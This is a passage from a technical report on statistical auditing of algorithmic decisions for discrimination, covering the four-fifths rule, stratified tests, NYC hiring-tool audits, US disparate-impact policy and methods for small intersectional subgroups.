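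### How often the four-fifths rule errs

The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. Suppose an employer selects from two groups of 20 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of being selected. By exact calculation, the first group's selection rate will be below 80% of the second's in 23% of samples. The reverse is equally likely, so the rule raises a false warning about one group or the other almost half the time. It also misses real gaps. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher in 37% of samples.

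Bigger groups help, but only if selection is common. With 500 applicants in each group and a 50% selection rate, false warnings almost disappear. With 100 in each group and a 10% rate, which is closer to the rate in a fraud model, a given group's rate falls below 80% of the other's by chance 29% of the time. That is worse than with 20 in each group and a 50% rate, because the ratio depends on the ten or so people selected in each group, not on all 100.

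Researchers have known about the problem since soon after the agencies announced the rule, when *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* examined it quantitatively. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated hiring with no difference between the groups and still found frequent violations. Also requiring a statistically significant result reduced these false alarms, but the combined test misses every real gap that the ratio misses, as well as those that the significance test fails to detect.

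The opposite complaint is that in large samples, significance tests flag gaps too small to matter, such as the half-point difference among 100,000 claimants in the previous section. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes a version of this point in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group. Statistically, this is close to right, because no two groups have exactly equal rates and a large enough sample will show the difference.

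Some courts have therefore asked whether a gap matters in practice. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 50 of 64 Black candidates passed a promotion exam, compared with 455 of 508 white candidates. The difference was 2.68 standard deviations, but the impact ratio was 0.87, and two more Black passes would have brought the difference below two standard deviations. The appeals court found the gap too small to matter in practice. Counting how many individual results would have to change is a crude check, but it is easy to follow and works for an algorithm's flags as well as for exams.

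### Combining years and offices

The Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, but adding the years together can hide a gap between groups. The Mantel-Haenszel method, published in 1959 for studies of disease, keeps the years apart. The auditor makes a table for each year or office (a stratum), computes how many flags group B would be expected to receive if that stratum's flags had fallen at random, and adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers.

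For one stratum with N people, K of them flagged, the expected number of flags in group B is E = nB × K/N, and its variance is V = nA × nB × K × (N − K) / [N²(N − 1)]. If O is the number of flags group B really received, the test statistic is

z = (ΣO − ΣE) / √ΣV.

For the table of 100 people, O is 6, E is 3.6 and V is 2.39. If three years in a row give this same table, group B has 18 flags against an expected 10.8, z is 2.69, and the p-value is about 0.007, although no single year comes near significance. The method also estimates the size of the gap as a single odds ratio. Here the odds of a flag in group B are 2.4 times those in group A.

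Comparing like with like matters when offices differ. Imagine that the North office flags 30% of everyone and the South office flags 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30 of 100 flagged | 30 of 100 flagged |
| South | 40 of 400 flagged | 5 of 50 flagged |
| Both offices | 70 of 500 (14%) | 35 of 150 (23%) |

The combined row has a p-value of about 0.007, even though neither office treats the groups differently. The Mantel-Haenszel expected count for group B is 35, which equals its actual count, so z is zero.

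That zero does not necessarily clear the agency. If the North office has more investigators because it serves a poorer district, a lawyer would want to argue about whether that is justified. If the agency set a lower threshold in North because so many members of group B live there, stratifying by office hides the discrimination the audit is looking for. An auditor should stratify only by factors that the agency did not choose using group membership or because of it, but can seldom tell from the data which those are. Experts in employment cases have the same disagreement over job grade, since an employer that discriminates in promotions can use the resulting grades to explain unequal pay.

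The method also misleads when the gap changes direction. In the opening section's example, the model wrongly flagged 15% of honest people in group B in one year and 5% in the next, compared with 10% in group A in both years. Group B has 6.5 more wrong flags than expected in the first year and 6.5 fewer in the second, so the combined statistic is exactly zero. Because the formula has good power to detect a gap that points the same way everywhere but almost none to detect one that reverses, the auditor has to look at the separate tables too, however noisy they are. Strata in which one group is absent or nobody is flagged add nothing, so splitting the data very finely discards cases. If the same claimants appear in several years, the strata are not independent and the p-value is too small.

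### When selection is the harm

The four-fifths rule was written for hiring, where selected applicants are offered a job. When an agency selects a claimant, it opens an investigation, so an auditor who applies the rule there has to decide whether to compare groups by the ratio of their selection rates or of their non-selection rates.

The invented agency in the opening section passed the rule when it was applied to the share of each group that the model did not flag, even though the model flagged group B more often. A model can pass this way even if it flags one group twice as often as another. If it flags 20% of one group and 10% of the other, the impact ratio of the flag rates is 2, but the unflagged shares are 80% and 90%, a ratio of 0.89.

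If the four-fifths rule is applied to the share of each group left unflagged, the ratio between groups must be at least 0.8. A model that flags 10% of the best-treated group then fails only if it flags more than 28% of another group. If it flags 5% of the best-treated group, the limit is 24%. A model that flags fewer than 20% of every group can never fail, even if it flags one group fifty times as often as another. Most agencies can investigate only a small share of claims, so nearly every fraud model in use would pass. The choice of rate matters in practice because agencies including Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have used the four-fifths rule.

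A US federal appeals court dealt with almost exactly this problem in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department had tested officers' hair for drugs and fired some of those who tested positive. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive, compared with about 0.3% of those on white ones, so the ratio of pass rates was 0.99. The court held that the officers had shown disparate impact because the difference was far too large to be chance. It refused to require practical significance as well, or to let the four-fifths rule decide the case. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Waisome*, but base rates explain part of the difference, because the ratio of pass rates is always close to 1 when failures are rare in both groups.

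When the four-fifths rule is inverted and applied to flag rates, the gap it allows between groups depends on how often the comparison group is flagged. The minimum ratio of 0.8 becomes a maximum of 1.25. If the comparison group is flagged at 10%, the limit for the other group is 12.5%, or 25 more people per thousand. If the comparison group is flagged at 1%, the limit is 1.25%, or 2.5 more people per thousand. How serious each gap is depends on what an investigation does to people, which a fixed ratio doesn't measure. A careful report gives both rates and the number of additional people flagged, and uses the ratio as a summary.

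The second half of the employment framework transfers better. An employer whose test has an adverse impact has to show that the test predicts performance on the job. The equivalent for a fraud model is evidence that flagged cases contain errors, and about as often in the group the model flags more as in other groups. That evidence comes from investigations the agency chose to carry out, and a separate section covers the problems this causes. Employers should also prefer an equally good procedure with less adverse impact. This rule is easier to apply to a model than to an exam, because an agency can rerun old cases with a different threshold or without a suspect variable and count the flags.

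The Guidelines let the agencies look mainly at the "bottom line", the result of the whole hiring process. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way. This reasoning applies even more strongly to flags, because a claimant cleared after three months of bank statements and home visits has already been harmed by the investigation.

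### What the European court asks of the figures

European law has no four-fifths rule. In *Enderby* (1993), British speech therapists, nearly all of them women, earned less than pharmacists and clinical psychologists, professions with far more men. The Court of Justice held that when significant statistics show an appreciable difference in pay for work of equal value, the employer has to justify it. The Court left national courts to judge whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect purely chance or short-term effects.

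The European Court of Justice repeated these conditions in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The Court thought that, on the face of it, the percentage of women was not "considerably smaller", but added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it was persistent and fairly constant over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords held that the gap had lasted long enough to need justification, but accepted the government's justification.

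The *Seymour-Smith* figures show the same ambiguity as the flag rates. Women were 0.89 times as likely as men to qualify, but 1.38 times as likely not to (31.1% against 22.6%). The Court recommended looking at both those who can meet a condition and those who cannot, which is also sensible when auditing a fraud model.

Neither judgment gives a minimum number of people, a p-value or a ratio. Both do address whether a gap lasts, which American tests largely do not, since no p-value from a single year can show that. The requirement of persistence suits a statute that stays in force for decades. But a claimant challenging a model that an agency retrains every year may never have a long, constant series, because the model that produced last year's figures no longer exists. Applied strictly, the requirement would protect the agency that changes its system most often. A national court could instead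 treat successive versions as one practice, and the Mantel-Haenszel method would then be a natural way to combine their results.

### Audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is the best-known attempt to turn the impact ratio into a routine audit. For each hiring tool, an independent auditor computes selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. For tools that produce a score, the share of each category scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The employer publishes the results. The law sets no pass mark and requires no test of whether a ratio could be due to chance.

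The city's rules let the auditor leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary states the reason and the category's size and rate. This is an odd way to protect against noise, because precision depends on the number of people in a category rather than their share of the data. In an audit of 400 applicants, 2% is eight people, so the auditor must compute a ratio for a category of nine. In an audit of a million, the auditor may skip a category of 15,000, even though the data are enough to estimate its rate to within a percentage point. The rule is also most likely to exclude combinations of characteristics, which the law deliberately added.

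Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which 5% of employers had posted an audit and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. Both figures are somewhat suspect. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The 96% includes only audits that employers were willing to post, and an employer with a bad ratio can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply.

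Even a correctly calculated impact ratio can hide important information. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored by one vendor, pymetrics, based on how applicants played online games. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which clearly passes, although the sample is so large that the gap is more than 30 standard errors.

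The researchers then analyzed each position separately, as the Guidelines do. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate was less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the z-statistic was at least 1.96. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Because they tested hundreds of positions at once, they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires smaller p-values to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at or below 5%.

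| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Chance alone would produce a rate close to the white applicants' 1.9%, but not the Black applicants' 17.6%. The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants and well under half of those for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main result, but they note that the uncorrected ones may matter as much for enforcement, since an agency can choose which positions to investigate. The positions with adverse impact received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

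More than half of the applicants had not reported a race in one of the four groups the study compares. The researchers expect their figures to be too low as a result, because some positions fall below the 30-person minimum and affected applicants go uncounted. That seems right for the number of positions, but it is unknown whether applicants who did not report their race fared better or worse than those who did.

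Their main criticism of Local Law 144 is that the city's guidance allows a vendor to supply an auditor with data pooled from several employers. If a tool recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the pooled ratio of men's and women's selection rates could still be perfect. The same problem arises when an agency uses one model in thirty offices or an auditor works from a national total. Splitting the data by position reduces statistical power, however, and a position with 25 Black applicants drops out of the study. A Mantel-Haenszel test across positions would include those applicants, but positions where the tool favors a group could then offset positions where it disadvantages that group.

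### Where federal enforcement stands

By late 2026 the federal government had stopped enforcing most of the law from which these methods came, although Congress had not changed it. The Office of Legal Counsel opinion of June 9, 2026 declares the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on effects alone. Under its reading of Title VII, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while a plaintiff has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intent, for example in suits over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination.

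The opinion binds the executive branch, but courts may disagree with it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says employers can still be liable because the opinion lacks the force of law. In *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, a report by the human resources association SHRM, an employment lawyer notes that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and that the Guidelines remain codified. That may soon change, as the EEOC had submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations through an interim rule.

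The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact before the text changed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Its only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can carry biases. Three years earlier, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had explained how to assess adverse impact in such tools. Outside employment, the Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes the same decision at the Federal Trade Commission.

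Whether someone scored by a public agency can bring a disparate impact claim depends on what the agency is scoring them for. A job applicant to a city government can still bring one under Title VII, but a benefits claimant in the same city has to rely on Title VI, which no longer offers such a claim. The benefits claimant could still present a doubled flag rate as evidence of intent, but would need other evidence as well.

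The data these tests need may disappear along with the rules. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) says the commission voted 2–1 in December to end them. The commission had used the figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Some state laws and the Guidelines may still require employers to collect the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. If an employer stopped collecting it, neither the employer nor anyone suing it could run any of the tests in this section.

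## Testing many small intersectional subgroups

Employment cases usually compare a few broad groups, such as applicants of four races. An agency that wants to know how its model treats young fathers born abroad has to combine age, sex, parental status and country of birth. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups, so the same people are divided into smaller groups.

### How fast the data run out

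Suppose an agency has 3,000 applications and records each applicant's sex (2 categories), age band (5), origin (4) and whether they have children (2). That makes 80 subgroups of about 38 people on average. If the model flags 10% of everyone else, it would have to flag about 31% of a subgroup of 38 for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Groups defined by a rare combination of traits are much smaller. Suppose half of the applicants are women, 15% are in the oldest age band, 5% are in the smallest origin group, and 20% have children. If these traits are unrelated, the agency has about two applications from mothers in the oldest age band and the smallest origin group. It has about 250 from childless men in the largest age band (30% of applicants) and the largest origin group (70%).

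Subgroups in real datasets shrink just as quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients from American hospital records. The sample contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, 8 had fewer than ten patients. The clinical audit in *KAISEN* covered 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Even without age, Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit that combines three yes-or-no traits, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

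Auditors often drop the smallest subgroups or merge them into an "other" category. Merging can hide disparities. If the model flags 20% of one small group and nobody in another of the same size, the merged group has an unremarkable flag rate of 10%. Even a group defined by a single characteristic can have too few people, as with Barcelona's non-binary job seekers. An agency with no data on origin can't form most of these subgroups at all, which is why the section on student grants turns to clustering without demographic data.

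### One false alarm in twenty

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 80 tests, the chance is 98%, and the auditor should expect about four false alarms. Four "significant" subgroups out of 80 are therefore no evidence against the model.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 80 subgroups, each p-value must be below 0.05/80, or 0.000625, and the chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend it only when membership in the groups is independent, but the guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For overlapping groups, the correction is stricter than necessary.

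The Bonferroni correction makes it much harder to find real gaps. In a subgroup of 100 people, it cuts the chance of detecting a flag rate of 20% against 10% from about 70% to about 18%. It also raises the number of people needed per subgroup to detect a gap between 10% and 15% from roughly 400 to about 930. For 80 subgroups of equal size, that means roughly 75,000 applications instead of 32,000.

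The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which the hiring study in the previous section used, is less strict, because it limits only the share of false alarms among the reported groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroup audits. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that group and every group ranked above it. Suppose 11 of the 80 subgroups have p-values below 0.05, and these are the six smallest:

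| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.000625 | 0.001250 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.000625 | 0.001875 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 0.000625 | 0.002500 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.000625 | 0.003125 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.000625 | 0.003750 |

The auditor reports 11 groups without a correction, five with Benjamini-Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fourth group, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth group's p-value is within its limit. In statistics, the false discovery rate is the share of false alarms among reported groups, but fairness audits also use the term for the share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong. An audit report that uses the term in both senses should define each.

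Subgroups often overlap (women under 25 are also women), so their tests are not independent. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that in large samples Benjamini-Hochberg still limits the share of false alarms across overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person is flagged, and the auditor knows the comparison rate in advance. Most auditors have to estimate that rate from the same records. In the paper's simulated audits of an income model, which broke this assumption, the share of false alarms stayed well below the 10% limit set.

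How strict to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Cherian and Candès use the looser standard to report disparities and the stricter one to certify that a group is treated acceptably, because they think a false certificate does more harm than a false report. For audits meant to certify a violation, Tang and colleagues combine Benjamini-Hochberg with a test that reports a violation only if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. The tolerance prevents many false alarms. If a model flags 10% of everyone and the tolerance is five points, an exact test in a group of 38 reports a violation only when the model flags at least 10 of them. If the group's true rate is also 10%, this happens by chance about 0.3% of the time. Across 80 such groups, the auditor should expect about 0.3 false alarms instead of four. But the auditor will also miss more real gaps that are only slightly above the tolerance.

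### Size-adaptive testing

Corrections for multiple tests assume that each p-value is valid, which is doubtful in a subgroup of ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, by Antonio Ferrara and four co-authors, uses one test for larger groups and another for small ones.

The auditor compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and sorts the applications into four cells: flagged and not flagged inside the subgroup, and flagged and not flagged outside it. If every cell has at least 30 people, the auditor uses a Wald test, a version of the z-test that computes the standard error from the two separate flag rates:

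SE = √[pS(1 − pS)/nS + pR(1 − pR)/nR]

where S is the subgroup and R is the rest.

If any cell has fewer than 30 people, the auditor uses a Bayesian estimate. This starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different rates are before the auditor sees any data. The default prior, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1, 1), gives equal weight to every way of dividing people among the four cells, and has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each cell. Combining it with the counts, which follow a multinomial distribution, gives another Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the four counts, each increased by one. The auditor draws many sets of cell probabilities from this distribution, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as a credible interval. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor reports a disparity.

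Suppose the model flags 8 of the 38 people in a subgroup (21%) and 296 of the other 2,962 (10%). One cell contains only 8 people, so the auditor uses the Bayesian estimate. The credible interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 26 percentage points, so the auditor reports a disparity. The Wald interval would have included zero (−2 to 24 points), and the auditor would not have reported one.

The two methods disagree here partly because of the prior. It adds one imaginary flagged person and one imaginary unflagged person to each group, which pulls a small group's estimated rate towards 50%, far from the 10% that a fraud model typically flags. In a group of ten, the Bayesian test reports harm as soon as the model flags three people. A model that gives everyone a 10% chance of being flagged will flag three or more of the ten 7% of the time, more than the 5% false alarm rate the test is supposed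 to allow. An agency that rarely flags people should use a prior centred on its actual flag rate. The paper tries priors of this kind, based on the training data.

### The smallest group in which a gap can show

When 30% of the population receives the unfavorable outcome, the test reports a disparity in a group of 10 only if at least 6 members receive it. The minimum rises to 8 when the population rate is 40%, and to 9 when it is 50%.

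The limits are most severe when the unfavorable outcome is very common. If a grant program refuses 90% of applicants, the test cannot find that the program disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are refused. Under the test's prior, when everyone in a group of n people is refused, the lower end of the interval for the group's refusal rate is 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), which first exceeds 0.9 when n is 35.

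These limits apply to observed rates, so if a group's true rate is exactly at the limit, the test will miss the disparity about half the time.

The researchers tried the method on two standard datasets. Adult contains American census records, which are used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants and is named after a tool that American courts use to score their risk of reoffending. The researchers split each dataset at random 20 times, each time training a new model on two-thirds of the records and testing every subgroup on the rest. They compared their test with a rule that flags any gap larger than ten points. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the rule flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them.

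The Wald test was unreliable for very small subgroups. Two girls in the Adult data had their race listed as "other", and the Wald interval for that subgroup's gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49. For the 1,522 Black people in the test data, the two methods agreed to within 0.3 points. Across all subgroups and splits, the combined method found 1,097 violations. Using the Wald test for every subgroup with at least one person in each cell raised the count to 1,159. Most of the extra 62 are probably false alarms, but nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets.

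The published procedure tests each subgroup at 5% without correcting for the number of tests. An agency that ran it on 80 subgroups would get about four false alarms, so it should apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the p-values. The follow-up paper, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, applies this correction when it counts violations.

The follow-up also turns the interval into a score, the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. For the 8 flags among 38 people, the gap is 11 points but the significant excess is only about 1. Averaging the scores over all subgroups gives one number for comparing models, but the average falls for the same model when an auditor splits the population more finely, because this adds subgroups that are too small to score above zero.

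The paper uses the same idea in training, so that a model gives up accuracy only to close gaps that the data support. On a German credit dataset with 500 training records and 32 subgroups, almost no gap was significant. A version that tried to close every gap anyway predicted about as poorly as giving every applicant a 50% chance. However, the method leaves a real disparity affecting a small group uncorrected until there is enough data to confirm it.

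### Bounds that hold for every group at once

When an auditor scans 80 subgroups and reports the worst one, chance partly determines which subgroup looks worst. Cherian and Candès provide bounds that remain valid however the auditor chooses the subgroup.

The method uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. For each subgroup, it calculates how far the gap in the new sample is from the gap in the original data and scales this deviation by the group's size. It then keeps the largest scaled deviation across all subgroups. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor takes the 95th percentile of these largest deviations and uses it to set the margin of error for every subgroup. Because the margins are based on the largest deviation in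 any subgroup, there is a 95% chance in large samples that all the bounds are correct. Overlapping groups tend to deviate together, so the margins are narrower than Bonferroni's.

The smallest subgroups benefit least. In the version the researchers recommend, the margin is proportional to one over the square root of the group's size for groups above about 1% of the sample, and to one over the square of the size for smaller groups. In an audit of 3,000 applications, 1% is 30 people. A subgroup of 15 would have a margin four times as wide as a subgroup of 30, instead of the usual 1.4 times, and its bound would usually be useless.

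The guarantee also requires a fairly large sample. In one set of simulations, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in about 88% of trials with 800 or 1,600.

The researchers then audited COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, using every combination of race, sex and age group. They looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was at least five points above average and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups to 10%. Earlier work had shown that COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Because the new audit also grouped defendants by age, it could show that the disparity among Black defendants was concentrated among the young, and that nearly every subgroup under 25 had a high false positive rate, whatever its race.

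### What a measure must do when groups are tiny

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that many fairness measures fail on moral grounds, apart from any statistical problems. They set three requirements for any measure that covers tiny groups.

Minimal justice is the requirement that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. It rules out the size weighting described earlier, under which a group one-tenth the size of another could have a gap ten times as large. Disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in records, so a group may be small only in the data, and weighting by size can remove protection from the people who most need it.

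Consistent conceptualization means that a measure should apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. A measure based on equality violates this requirement if it allows severe discrimination as long as few people suffer it. Himmelreich and colleagues make this criticism of Molina and Loiseau's proposal to limit the expected number of people who face a large disparity.

Incentive compatibility means that nobody should be able to improve the score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know are wrong. Suppose a model is correct for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The accuracy gap, weighted by the group's share of the data, is 0.007. If the agency collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the same model's weighted gap rises to 0.14, so collecting more data makes the score worse. Requiring equal flag rates creates an incentive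 to make wrong predictions, because an agency could equalize the rates by flagging people it knows to be honest.

Their alternative is the fixed minimum accuracy used in the optimist's and pessimist's tests described earlier. The optimist's score is the highest minimum that the data don't rule out for any group, and the pessimist's is the highest that the data support for every group. The two scores can depend on different people. In the Adult data, the optimist's score came from 4,256 white men in their fifties, and the pessimist's from ten men in their sixties whose race was "other". In another dataset, the pessimist's score came from a single person, and the formula gave an impossible minimum accuracy of −0.11. The researchers present both scores as illustrations and don't correct for multiple tests. Such corrections would widen the gap between the scores.

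A minimum standard also can't replace a comparison between groups in a discrimination case. If the standard is to wrongly flag no more than 15% of honest people in any group, a model that wrongly flags 14% of one group and 2% of another would pass, although the legal test is whether a rule puts one group at a disadvantage compared with others. A fixed standard doesn't solve the problem of small numbers either, because nearly all the uncertainty in comparing a small group with a large one comes from the small group.

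### Partial pooling

Tests and bounds use only the records of a subgroup and its comparison group. Partial pooling estimates a small subgroup's rate by combining its data with information from similar groups.

Suppose the model flags 3 of 12 people in a subgroup, a raw rate of 25%. If the flag rate in similar groups is about 10%, the auditor might use a prior that adds 50 imaginary people, 5 of them flagged. The pooled rate is then (3 + 5)/(12 + 50), or about 13%. The weight on the group's own data is n/(n + 50), here about 19%. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups, uses the same formula for this weight. The weight grows with the number of people in the group, so if the model keeps flagging a quarter of them, the pooled rate reaches 17.5% with 50 people, 22% with 200 and about 24% with 1,000.

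The number 50 expresses how much the auditor thinks groups differ. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use the weight

σ²/(σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and d is the variance of one group's raw rate due to chance. The formula comes from a 1979 method for surveys with few respondents in each area. A prior worth 50 people at 10% implies that true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of about four points. It is better to estimate this variation from the data than to guess it.

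Pooling can hide real mistreatment of one group. The prior in the example assumes that only about one subgroup in 400 has a true flag rate above 25%, so it nearly rules out what the audit is supposed to find. Even if the model flagged all 12 people in the subgroup, the pooled estimate of its flag rate would be only 27%. The average of other groups is also least informative for groups in unusual situations, which have the most reason to fear unusual treatment.

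The raw rate is also a poor guide for small groups. If a model flags everyone at a rate of 10%, it flags three or more people in 11% of groups of 12. Among 80 such groups, about nine would have a raw rate of 25% or higher by chance. Pooling still uses the group's own data. In the example, the auditor puts the chance that the group's true rate exceeds 15% at 12% before seeing the data and at 29% after seeing 3 flags among 12 people, which may justify a closer look at the group's files. Unlike size weighting, pooling makes a real gap more visible as the agency collects more records, whatever the group's share of the population.

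The reply shows that pooling is more accurate on average, but that doesn't help a claimant in the one mistreated group. Kawano and colleagues point out that errors in the shared model matter most in the smallest groups, whose estimates rely on it most. Those groups also have too little data to reveal the error. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled rates and test the raw counts separately. If the algorithm flagged all 12 people in a group, that test would clearly show the disparity.

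### Structured regression across subgroups

The pooling example used one average for everyone, but a subgroup of older Hispanic women has more in common with other older people, other Hispanic people and other women than with the population as a whole. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to decide how much the estimate for each subgroup should rely on data from each of the broader groups it belongs to.

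Their regression predicts each subgroup's rate from its characteristics. It has a term for each sex, age band and race, and another for each of the 32 combinations, so it can reproduce a subgroup's raw rate if the data support it. Seven more terms describe the group's medical history and outcomes. The researchers fit the regression with the lasso, a method that penalizes large terms and sets many terms to zero. With no penalty the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same average. The researchers choose the penalty by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data and checking which penalty predicts it best.

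To test the method, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew every subgroup's true rate. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared each method's estimates with the true rates. Structured regression and two simpler pooling methods had much smaller errors than the raw rates, especially in subgroups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be most accurate in the small subgroups, and one of the simpler methods was slightly better in the large ones. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. An older Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true rate too often.

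This is good evidence because the researchers could check every estimate, but the patients came from the same population as the sample. An agency that uses the method on next year's claimants can't assume this. It also has to choose the extra terms carefully. If it includes the number of earlier investigations, the regression may attribute a gap to that history when past discrimination caused it.

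The regression also lets an auditor avoid testing 80 subgroups one at a time. The auditor fits one version with terms for sex, age and origin, and another that adds terms for their combinations. A single test then shows whether the combinations improve the fit, which would suggest that the audited model treats some subgroups, such as older women born abroad, differently from what their age, sex and origin would each predict. After a positive result, the auditor still has to find the subgroup responsible. A negative result may only mean that the data are thin. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that the share of patients the model selected varied with sex, age and race even after they accounted for medical history. They found no detectable differences in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result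 inconclusive.

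## What changing populations do to fairness measures

The methods described so far assume that the people in an audit resemble the people the model will score next. This assumption can fail within a year or two, as a later section describes for models in Cook County and the Dutch probation service. When a population changes, some fairness measures change even though the model treats each kind of case as before, while others do not. An auditor who sees a new gap between groups therefore has to work out whether the model or the population caused it.

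### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is in the mix of claimants. Suppose the invented agency flags 15% of group A and 24% of group B, and group B grows from a fifth of claimants to half. The overall flag rate rises from 16.8% to 19.5%, although neither group's rate has changed. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the overall rate changes linearly with a group's share of the population. The slope is the gap between the groups' rates, so a change in the mix leaves the overall rate unchanged only if there is no gap. Their result assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same, but in practice a category such as "born abroad" can come to include many more newly arrived refugees.

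The base rate can also change by different amounts in different groups. A new reporting duty might cause many more errors among self-employed claimants than among others, and a recession might push one region's workers into irregular jobs that are hard to declare correctly.

The meaning of a feature can change over time. A sudden drop in declared income may be a fair sign of hidden earnings in an ordinary year, but in a year of mass layoffs it mostly means that someone lost a job. A model trained on ordinary years will then wrongly flag more honest people, especially in the groups that lost the most jobs.

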